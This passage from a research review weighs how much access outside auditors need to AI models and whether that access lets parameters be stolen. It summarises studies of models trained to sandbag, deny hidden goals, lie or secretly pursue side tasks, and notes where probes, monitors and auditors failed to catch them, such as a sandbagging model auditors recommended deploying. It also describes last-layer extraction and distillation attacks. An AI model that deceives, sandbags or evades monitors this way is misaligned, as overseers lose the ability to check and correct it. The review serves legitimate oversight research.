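Google's support deserves some weight, since Google builds closed models and would have to provide the access. But evaluators also took part in the workshops, and the conclusions don't favour secrecy. The first recommendation in Hurel and colleagues' summary is that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation. It seems reasonable to use the matrix as a checklist of what could go wrong, but not to treat its ratings as measurements.

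### Where the two sides disagree

Few people on either side want auditors to leave with a copy of the weights, and few think that text-only testing finds every fault. The two sides disagree on four questions, and evidence could largely settle each of them.

- How much do internals add to an audit? Advocates have good arguments that querying misses some faults. A developer can accept them and still doubt that activations would reveal enough of those faults to justify the trouble. The best evidence would come from giving auditors the same model with and without its internals and comparing what they find.
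- What can someone recover from the signals an auditor sees? Charnock and colleagues consider white-box access the greatest security risk because activations and gradients might help an evaluator reconstruct parameters. The answer may differ between logits, activations and gradients, and it may also depend on how many of them the auditor collects. Private text needs a separate answer, because a signal that is useless for copying a model could still reveal what a user wrote.
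- Do auditors give thieves a new route to the weight file? Employees can already reach a developer's systems, and outsiders can try to break in. An auditor adds another set of credentials and perhaps a new interface to attack. How much this matters depends on what the credentials open and on how well the company protects the file from everyone else.
- Can better design remove the conflict? Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably reduce the risks enough, but they note that the privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient and easier to run. Companies may also lack staff with the time or experience to set them up. Secrecy is a concern for auditors as well, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out, because a developer that sees the test questions could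 compromise the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log and review auditors' sessions to prevent theft, and a full log would show the developer those questions.

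## How much internal access improves an audit

The most direct way to measure what internal access adds is to run the same audit with and without it, as several research groups did in 2025 and 2026. Access made a large difference to some audits and almost none to others, and sometimes an auditor without it could do nearly as well by sending more queries.

Auditors need access, data and computing power, so a developer who refuses one of these might be able to offer more of another. Goyal and colleagues designed their study around this kind of substitution. They simulated three audits, using a probe as the auditor, and varied all three resources together. Access started at the model's output and moved inward one layer at a time. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times because a single run can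 do well or badly by luck.

The first audit estimated a model's fairness gap, which is how much its average prediction differs between two groups of people. If *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for person *x*, then

gap = | average of *f*(*x*) in group A − average of *f*(*x*) in group B |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and the probe estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 queries.

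The second audit looked for a dishonest developer. When the auditor submits an input, the developer secretly runs the model on a similar input that gets the opposite answer, and reports that answer instead. The probe had to distinguish genuine responses from swapped ones, using another 1,500 small classifiers.

The third audit looked for lies in four downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In one case, Llama was told to deceive the user, and when asked whether Bishkek was a city, it replied that Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. A reply counted as a lie only if the model normally got the answer right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions to deceive.

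| Audit | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | 0.01 to 0.03 lower | 0.04 to 0.10 lower, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 lower |
| Swapped responses (AUROC) | 0.08 higher with the logit, another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, almost nothing with the middle one and 0.05 with the first | Higher, up to about 100 queries per model | Little change, except for the smallest probes |
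| Lies (AUROC) | 0.13 higher with the last hidden layer, then 0.01 or less for each further layer | 0.17 higher without hidden layers, 0.06 higher with them | At most 0.035 higher |

Access hardly mattered for fairness because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate with enough outputs. A company facing a discrimination audit of its hiring software could reasonably cite this result if it preferred to offer unlimited queries instead of activations. But the classifiers in the experiment took only five numbers as input, so the exact figures won't carry over to larger systems.

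The swapped responses gave the opposite result. A probe that had only the model's yes-or-no answer scored 0.50, which is chance, and adding queries or parameters didn't improve it. The developer had chosen the answer to be plausible, so a "yes" didn't reveal which input produced it. The first hidden layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and still contains information that later layers have lost. Goyal and colleagues expect that many layers of activations would be harder for a developer to fake than a single answer, but they didn't test faked activations.

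An auditor trying to detect lies could make up for most, but not all, of the missing internal access by running more queries. With no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.90 on average. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Someone also has to label each transcript as honest or a lie, which may be harder in a real audit than getting the transcripts.

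The benefit of full access also depended on the model. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. A regulator who based an access rule on tests of Gemma would probably require too little access from Mistral's makers.

### One layer or all of them

The lie-detection result gives a developer worried about exposure some reason to share only the last hidden layer, since that layer provided nearly all the benefit. An auditor who wants to detect a known kind of lie probably doesn't need every activation in the model, and one who asks for all of them should explain why.

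But the experiment doesn't show that the last layer is the best one to share. Goyal and colleagues always added layers in the same order, starting from the output, so any improvement from information that all the layers contain was attributed to the last layer. A middle layer might have done just as well by itself. Once the probe had reached 0.98, the other layers could also add little. And auditors need different layers for different questions. The probe for swapped responses gained from the first hidden layer, and the Dallas experiment worked by changing a vector in the middle of the model.

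A bigger problem is that the probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With all the layers and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on three unfamiliar kinds. In one of the unfamiliar kinds, the model deliberately gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question from a user who said they wanted to cause harm. Probes with full access did no better than guessing on this kind, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

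More access sometimes made this worse. On the multiple-choice lies, probes did best with only the log-probabilities and slightly worse with access to hidden layers. More training data also slightly lowered scores on unfamiliar lies, by an average of 0.015 to 0.028 for probes with hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were learning details of the familiar lies, such as traces of the instruction to deceive, that the unfamiliar lies lacked. Granting the remaining layers would not have solved the problem in these tests. An auditor usually doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so the 0.67 is probably a better guide to a real audit than the 0.99.

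### When more queries can replace internals

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give a more general account of when internals can help. Suppose an auditor wants to predict a model's decision *Y* on a new input *X*. The auditor already has some past queries and answers, *D*, and perhaps the model's own explanation, *V*. Let *W* be a reading of the model's internals. If Acc is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

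0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

*I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the internals reveal about the decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If it is zero, the internals can't improve the prediction. Every useful query or honest explanation adds to *D* or *V* and may reduce how much the internals can add.

To test this, they fine-tuned a small Gemma model 720 times, each time to make yes-or-no decisions by a different hidden rule. For example, one set of models decided whether to buy a car based on ten facts about it, only one to four of which mattered. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and then had to predict others. In some runs, it also saw the output of one tool for reading the model's internals.

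Some models explained their rule truthfully, and for these the auditor did best by reading the explanation. It reached 81.8% accuracy that way, compared with 79.4% using the best internals tool. Other models confidently gave a false explanation. For these, the auditor's accuracy was 75.0% from the ten decisions alone, 73.1% after reading the explanation, and 78.7% with the best internals tool.

That tool's advantage shrank as the auditor saw more decisions. When the auditor saw three decisions instead of ten and had no honest explanation, the tool added about ten percentage points. Goyal and colleagues also found, in a very different kind of audit, that access can substitute for data.

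The choice of tool mattered more than access itself. Only gradient-based tools helped reliably. The logit lens and several more elaborate ways of reading activations did not, apparently because they showed which facts the model was processing rather than which ones it used to decide. For each query, the gradient tools produced one relevance score for each of the ten facts. A developer could calculate these scores itself and share only them, which would expose far less than sharing the thousands of numbers in a single layer. However, the auditor would have to trust the developer's calculation and know which facts to ask about.

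*Pando* used models with two billion parameters that followed artificial rules, so it is weak evidence about large models. Zhong and colleagues argue that the tools' failures are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple planted rule is unlikely to do better on a real one.

### Lies that the text does not reveal

*Pando* suggests that internals are most valuable when the text is uninformative or misleading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which studies tools that translate activations into words, reports from earlier comparisons that white-box access helped less than researchers had hoped when the transcript already settled the question. It also reports that, across seven kinds of lie, every detector did worst when the transcript alone couldn't reveal the lie. If both findings held generally, auditors would need internals only when they couldn't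 rely on them.

To test the hard cases, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models at the UK's AI Security Institute to have a hidden belief or behaviour and to deny it. One of them treats every user as a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says it has no information, and nothing in that answer shows that it is false.

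Cooney and colleagues compared two activation probes, a detector based on log-probabilities, and an AI judge that read the model's written reasoning. They scored each by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so chance is 0.5. The probes and the log-probability detector had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. The judge scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed what the model believed. The judge would presumably find it much harder to catch a model that also kept its belief out of its written reasoning.

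They also rechecked a well-known result from Apollo Research, whose probe had caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging only 1% of ordinary replies. They found a mistake in how the released code set the probe's threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other evidence.

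Four months later, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, got much better results from some of the same models. They trained their probes on about 150,000 examples, many of them adapted from existing datasets. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe still told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, its AUROC was 0.90 to 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last.

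Part of the difference comes from the two groups' choice of metrics. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest replies, while balanced accuracy also depends on where the researchers set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they separated lies from honest replies better than their balanced accuracy suggests. The rest of the improvement probably comes from the larger training set and from probes that combine several layers, although the two tests weren't identical.

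The new probes complicate the case for sharing a single layer. They used six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, so an auditor who received only the last layer couldn't run them. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes that combine information across layers and tokens, which did clearly better on some tests. On the largest model, Kimi K3, these scored 0.98 at spotting sabotage, compared with 0.89 for a set of simple probes that each used one layer and one token.

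In the same paper, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a baseline that doesn't use activations. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the log-probabilities of a reply that admitted the lie and one that denied it. Across the eight models with hidden goals, the baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The auditor needs only the two log-probabilities, which is grey-box access, so it seems sensible to try this before asking for activations.

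How well the probes worked also depended on the role the model was playing. One model was trained to steer business customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and to behave normally with customers on a free plan. The probe recognised the model's false denials almost perfectly when a business customer asked about the hidden goal, but flagged only 2% of the denials when a free customer asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-plan role, may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who never put the model into its business-customer role would find nothing, even with full access to its activations.

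Probes also have a practical advantage over reading text. Hollinsworth and colleagues had AI agents carry out a programming task while secretly pursuing another one. The best probes scored 0.987 at spotting the secret steps, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest steps, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the secret steps than the main text monitor did. It also cost much less to run. The text monitors were at some disadvantage because they didn't get the agents' written reasoning. Some of the strongest commercial models also did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests.

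Earlier comparisons found smaller benefits. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which probes did only slightly better than black-box monitors at detecting deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) adds that the probes in that benchmark sometimes responded to irrelevant features of the text.

### Searching for an unknown fault

A lie detector is useful only once the auditor knows what to ask about. To study audits where the auditor doesn't know this, researchers run auditing games, in which one team trains a fault into a model and another team tries to find it.

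Advocates of deeper access often cite a 2025 auditing game in which Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access. The result can't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because a team may be able to find a hidden objective by searching the training data.

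*AuditBench* tests each set of tools separately. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, made 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

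The best tools didn't use the model's internals. In effect, they replaced that access with many varied, well-chosen prompts written by a second AI, which raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The prompts got text from the model in unusual ways, such as by writing the start of its reply or having it write the user's next message. Without the second AI, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat.

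Tools that used activations helped on some models and hurt on others. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Their clearest success was on a model biased against AI regulation. The auditing agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into recognisable features. Those features included AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent topics to ask about. But two black-box tools, which don't use activations, found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

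The agent often failed to follow up on good evidence. One model it audited cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have followed up. These results therefore depend as much on the auditor as on the access, and they don't prove that activations are useless.

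Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to keep secrets, such as a word or the user's gender, and gave an AI auditor different kinds of help to guess them. Access to the models' internals consistently helped, but black-box methods did best in all three settings. The most effective black-box method was starting the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and letting it finish the sentence.

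Some of these methods count as black-box because they involve only text, but normal customers can't necessarily use them. For example, Cywiński and colleagues note that sampling from a half-finished user message isn't a standard feature. On this evidence, a developer that refuses to share activations should still let auditors write any part of a conversation.

All of these faults were planted, which probably makes them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model in ways that tools can detect, while a fault that arose during ordinary training might be more spread out. The main examples from a leading commercial model are still Anthropic's readings of the model's unspoken awareness that it was being tested, which can't be checked against a known answer.

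### Changing the model to test it

Auditors sometimes need to know everything a model can do, but a model can sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. If it sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities, it could pass as safe. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used a game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two.

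The auditors had the weights, but in the first round they could not train the models or use gradients. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three normal models of sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine.

The activation probes had pointed to Cedar on many tests. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, partly because they also reacted to harmless habits. For instance, the opposing team had trained one innocent model to overuse double negatives, and these set off the deception probes. This suggests that activations are much less useful to an auditor who has no good way to check a tool's readings. The game's rules also banned the opposing team from training its models specifically to defeat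 the probes, so a determined developer could have made the auditors' job harder.

In the second round, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They mainly trained a model on a single correct answer from a test and then reran the test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors confidently identified it as a sandbagger. They still got only two of the five right, mainly because they ran out of time. Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised the other sandbagger's score by 35 percentage points on the one test where it was underperforming. The whole exercise took three or four people about two weeks of full-time work. In this case, a longer audit would probably have helped more than deeper access.

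Fine-tuning sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, by about ten percentage points in one case, so it is better at removing sandbagging than at proving that a model was doing it. That may be enough for a test of dangerous abilities, where the score the model can reach matters most. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which had learned to sandbag for its own reasons might resist fine-tuning more than these models did, and that one game with so few models can't give reliable success rates.

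In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether dangerous knowledge can be recovered after a developer has tried to remove it. They applied eight published removal methods to a small Llama model and checked the results with a multiple-choice biology test. They then tried to bring the knowledge back, either through prompts alone or by changing the model's activations or weights.

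The original model scored 70%. The removal method that did best overall lowered this to 26%, about the same as guessing, and the most effective prompts raised it only to 28%. An auditor with black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The most effective change to the model's internals raised the score to 66%, so the method had mostly hidden the knowledge.

That result clearly matters for a model whose weights are public or might leak. Che and colleagues argue that it also matters for a closed model, whose weights customers can't change, because tampering tests help predict how the model will hold up against prompts that nobody has tried yet. In their tests, success at tampering tended to correlate with success at prompting, and fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompts did. An auditor can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate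 of what prompts might achieve, although the pattern comes from one small model and isn't a guarantee.

In both studies, fine-tuning was among the most informative methods for an auditor, and the developer can run it on a separate copy of the model without showing the auditor any activations. When an audit is about what a model can do, a developer worried mainly about what its activations reveal may have more reason to allow fine-tuning than to share activations.

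## Whether a model's parameters can be reconstructed from logits, activations or gradients

Charnock and colleagues support their warning about white-box access by citing three papers on recovering, respectively, a model's internal parameters, embedding layers and weights. If the warning is right, a developer that shares activations reveals part of the model, even if the weight file never leaves its servers.

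None of the three papers studied a case where the model's owner supplied its activations. One used log-probabilities that ordinary customers could buy, another used the outputs of a private model built on a public one, and the third used gradients from networks far smaller than a language model.

### Logits and the last layer

To see how logits depend on weights, suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and its final vector *h* is a single number. The output weights are 2 for the first word, 1 for the second and −1 for the third. If *h* is 3, the logits are 6, 3 and −3. If *h* is 5, they are 10, 5 and −5. The logits keep the same proportions whatever the prompt, so if each set were plotted as a point, the points would all fall on one line. Someone who saw a few sets could conclude that *h* is a single number and that the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : −1. But they couldn't tell whether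 the weights were 2, 1 and −1 or 4, 2 and −2, because doubling the weights and halving *h* gives the same logits.

In a real model *h* has thousands of numbers and the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. With one row of output weights per token, the rows form a matrix *W*, and the full list of logits is

*z* = *W h*

The list of logits may be 100,000 numbers long, but it can vary in only as many independent ways as *h* has numbers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proved that the same limit applies to the probabilities a model computes from its logits, so an API that returns only probabilities doesn't hide it.

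The doubt about scale in the tiny model becomes a larger one here. For any invertible matrix *G*,

*W h* = (*W G*)(*G*⁻¹ *h*)

so the outputs fit *W G* just as well as *W*. Someone who has only logits can therefore recover the last layer "up to symmetries", which means that they get one of many equivalent versions and can't tell which one the developer uses.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this worked on commercial models by recovering the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through ordinary API access for under $20. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and OpenAI gave permission in advance. The recovered weights were nearly identical to the true ones once the team allowed for the symmetries. The attack also confirmed for the first time that the models' hidden sizes, the number of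 values in *h*, were 1,024 and 2,048.

The researchers also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries, but they didn't try, and they deleted the data for the layers they had extracted from other models. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Both companies had let customers see log-probabilities and raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and using the two features together made the attack about ten times cheaper.

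These models are now old, and the companies have changed the interfaces, but the finding still matters for audits because AL3 access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, includes full logits. Carlini and colleagues first worked out their method for a hypothetical API that returned every logit, which they called a strawman because they knew of no company that offered one. A developer that grants AL3 access should probably assume that the auditor could learn the model's hidden size and its last layer up to symmetries.

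### How much of the model the last layer is

The output matrix of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, contains about 1.5% of the model's parameters. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so the matrix has about 1.05 billion parameters out of 70.6 billion. The other 98.5% turn the prompt into *h*, so someone who stole only the output matrix would have no *h* to multiply it by. The output matrix is a larger share of small models, because vocabulary size doesn't shrink in proportion to the rest of the model.

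Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one. The last layer's outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, but earlier layers affect the output only through many non-linear steps. Two years later, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) still treated the last layer as a special case and noted that one doesn't expect to copy a multi-billion-parameter model from query access.

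The result still matters because hidden size often goes with total size, which companies keep secret. Carlini and colleagues also worried that knowing the last layer might improve other attacks, and that later researchers would find ways to recover more. Before their paper, many people would have guessed that a commercial language model's API couldn't leak any of its parameters, so developers have some reason to be careful about what the next paper might show.

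### The same property as a check on developers

Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California independently discovered the same weakness and viewed it more favorably. From nearly 6,000 GPT-3.5 Turbo outputs collected in February 2024, they estimated that the model's hidden size was at most about 4,600. They guessed 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data could only push the estimate up. Most known models with that hidden size have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo might use about that many for each token. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the true hidden size, so outsiders can't check the guess. Inferring the total number of parameters from the hidden size is even less reliable, because the model might contain many more parameters and use only some of them at a time.

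They were more interested in using the space of possible outputs as a signature. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. An output from one saved copy fitted only that copy's space, and not even the spaces of the copies saved just before and after it. Customers who track a model's signature could therefore learn whether a company has changed the model without telling them.

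| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same space | No update |
| Different logits, same space | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| A limited change to the space | A cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA |
| A different space | Full fine-tuning |

The third row is still an idea, since Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient way of detecting LoRA updates to future work. They also suggest using signatures to catch companies that sell access to an open model in breach of its licence. A matching signature would be good evidence of a breach, but a company could avoid a match by fine-tuning the model slightly.

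Auditors similarly can't always be sure that the model they tested is the one the company later released. Full logits from both would let them compare signatures, although the comparison would fail if the company had made a late change to the last layer for legitimate reasons. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the benefits of this openness outweigh the harm to developers, since knowing a rival's hidden size doesn't help a company improve its own model. OpenAI and Google evidently weighed these differently when they restricted their APIs, which deprived customers of part of a useful check.

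### Gradients and small networks

The paper that Charnock and colleagues cite on internal parameters, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), is about gradients. It examines tools that explain a model's decision by giving the gradient of its output with respect to the input. For some models, this gradient is enough to reconstruct the model. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 3 × income − 2 × debt. The gradient of the score with respect to income and debt is (3, −2), so an applicant can work out the whole formula from one explanation.

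In networks with more than one layer, the gradient varies with the input, so a single gradient isn't enough to reconstruct the network. Milli and colleagues studied two-layer networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, someone who can request gradients at inputs of their choice can build a network that behaves identically. The number of requests depends on the number of hidden units, not on the size of the input. Someone who sees only outputs needs more requests by a factor of about the input size, which could be hundreds or thousands for an image.

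They then tried larger networks, including an 18-layer image classifier, on handwritten digits and small photographs, training a second network to match the first one's gradients as well as its answers. On the digits, using gradients reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of about 100 when the queries were realistic images, and by at least 1,000 when they were random noise.

The proof is about rebuilding only a very simple network exactly, and Milli and colleagues left open whether it extends to even three layers. The experiments used deeper networks and showed that gradients can make imitation much faster. But they measured how accurately the second network classified images, so they don't show that anyone recovered the original weights.

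Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why this line of work doesn't scale to commercial language models.

- Language models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't estimate gradients by changing the input very slightly.
- They don't use ReLU.
- They contain parts, such as attention, that the methods can't handle.
- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers had extracted.
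- Their APIs return numbers with limited precision.

The first reason is weaker for an auditor with AL3 access, who would receive gradients without having to estimate them. The model's size and structure are still obstacles.

Access to a network's internals doesn't make its parameters easy to reconstruct, even when the network is small. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to rebuild small, fully connected networks using software that could read gradients, activations and even the true weights at several stages. On the largest artificial test network, the software recovered between 51 and 57 units of the deepest hidden layer when the network used a variant of ReLU, and none when the network used ordinary ReLU. Rebuilt copies of two classifiers of small photographs gave the same answer as the originals 56% and 58% of the time.

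This offers only limited reassurance, because Biswas and colleagues were developing a method for attackers who see only a model's final answer, and used the internals to fill gaps in it. A method designed around internals might do better. Their results do show that a copy can agree with a model very often without having the same parameters. On two of the smaller artificial networks, the copy and the original agreed around 99% of the time, but the researchers explain that this doesn't establish that they had found the original weights.

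### A private layer on a public model

For the claim about weights, Charnock and colleagues cite *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021). The paper studied text classifiers built on BERT, a language model Google had released publicly. BERT turns a text into a vector, and a company can add a small layer that sorts these vectors into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Attackers can download BERT but not the added layer, which the company keeps private.

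In the simplest case, the company leaves BERT unchanged, so the attackers can run BERT themselves to compute the exact vector that enters the private layer. The company's API returns the layer's output. With enough of these input-output pairs, the attackers can find the layer's weights by solving a set of linear equations. The copies that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues made this way agreed with the originals on every input tested.

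The "weights" here are very few. The larger of the two versions of BERT used produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a layer that sorts texts into three categories has about 2,300 parameters. The attackers already had the parameters of BERT itself, which number more than 100 million.

The attack was much weaker when the company had also fine-tuned BERT, because the attackers could then only approximate the right vectors using the public version. Agreement with the original reached 82% at best. On a three-category task, in which the model judges how two sentences relate, the attack did poorly and improved slowly with more queries. A second version first trained an imitation of the whole classifier and then solved for the last layer. This usually increased agreement with the original compared with imitation alone, by up to four percentage points.

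This setting is very different from that of a closed frontier model, whose developer has published none of it. The paper is more relevant to a business that lightly fine-tunes an open model and sells the result, because most of its product is already public. The paper also supports one narrow concern about activations, which is that anyone who knows both the inputs and outputs of a linear layer can work out its weights. A developer should therefore treat the last layer as exposed if an auditor can collect final-layer activations and full logits in bulk. That layer holds only about 1.5% of the parameters in a model like Llama 3.3 70B.

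### Single blocks from inside language models

None of the three papers that Charnock and colleagues cite recovered anything from the middle of a language model. Research published in 2026 has come closer by taking out one part of a model and studying it alone.

A large fraction of a language model's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) studied feed-forward blocks from three families of downloadable models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They could feed a block any vector and read the exact output vector. They also knew the block's dimensions and the type of function it used, but had no gradients and couldn't see inside it.

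With high-precision arithmetic, Shi and Fu's copies of the blocks had a typical error below 1%. For six Qwen layers it was below 0.001%, although these copies covered only 128 of each block's outputs. The Llama test also used a reduced version of the block, while the Gemma test used a complete one. Real models usually run with less precise arithmetic. In four tests under those conditions, the typical error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of the copies matched every stored weight. A slightly inaccurate copy might still be useful to a thief, but Shi and Fu didn't test a model assembled from many imperfect blocks.

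Shi and Fu's experiment assumes that a block's inputs and outputs are already known, and they are clear that it isn't an attack on a model behind an API. An API customer's text passes through other layers before it reaches a given block, and the block's output passes through more layers before the customer sees anything. According to Shi and Fu, nobody has found a way to work out a block's inputs and outputs from the final text or probabilities.

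Hasan and Vassilev (2026), of the US standards agency NIST, assumed the same kind of access in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. Using small image-recognition models structured like language models, they recovered the directions of a block's first set of weights with an average similarity above 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. They then fitted the rest of the block and put the copy into the original model, which gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images.

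Hasan and Vassilev also tested two obvious defences, rounding the outputs and adding random noise. Both worked well against the unadjusted attack, but average similarity rose back to about 0.91 once the attack was adjusted to allow for them. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on rounding alone to make an interface safe.

These experiments matter for audits because they assume someone can choose the vector that enters a middle layer and read the vector that leaves it, which no ordinary customer can do. Hasan and Vassilev say that such access might arise when a company splits a model across several machines. AL3 access also lets an auditor view and change a model's internal states, but the definition doesn't specify how freely. Neither paper tested an auditing interface, so the size of this risk is unknown. But a developer can reduce it without blocking the experiments that auditors most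 want to run. In the Dallas example, the auditor needed to swap one recognisable direction for another and see the model's answer. That requires much narrower permission than feeding a block large numbers of arbitrary vectors and keeping its exact outputs.

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that someone who can choose the input vectors and see the output can efficiently recover the parameters of a single attention head, the unit that determines which earlier tokens matter. They also proved that the parameters of several heads working together, as in real language models, cannot in general be recovered this way, because different parameters can produce exactly the same outputs.

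That second proof should give developers little reassurance, because a thief doesn't need the original parameters if another set behaves identically. Bhattamishra and colleagues add that extra assumptions about a model's structure could make the parameters recoverable again, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) is a later paper on the same problem. Both kinds of research, though, target single components. A working language model with dozens of layers is far more complex, and published research doesn't appear to have reconstructed a whole model from logits, activations or gradients.

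*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) ranks parameter recovery among the most technically challenging kinds of extraction and treats it as a particular concern for models that run on phones and other devices an attacker can physically handle. An auditor who works through an interface to a developer's servers does not have that physical access. Copying the weight file is a separate risk that depends more on the security of those servers than on anything the model computes.

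### Imitating the model instead

A competitor can get a useful model without the target's parameters through distillation, which requires only a large number of prompts and the target's answers to them. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing a layer is any worse for developers than distillation.

Distillation from outputs is an old technique. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019) described how to imitate BERT-based models accurately by querying them and fine-tuning the public version of BERT on the answers. OpenAI's 2025 complaint about DeepSeek concerned the same basic method on a far larger scale. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, notes that text-based methods are the only option for imitating a proprietary model.

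Many companies withhold their models' full written reasoning from customers, and that reasoning is probably valuable to anyone training an imitation. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports spending about $30,000 on API credits across all its experiments and informing the providers of the findings. By August 2026 the providers had added protections, and the paper's main results could no longer be reproduced. Even AL1 access includes raw written reasoning, so a developer worried mainly about distillation may have more to fear from the text it already shows evaluators than from the activations it refuses to show them.

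Activations could still make distillation more effective, because the imitating model (the student) can learn to match the intermediate steps of the original (the teacher). Several groups tested this in 2026, mostly to make cheaper models rather than to study theft.

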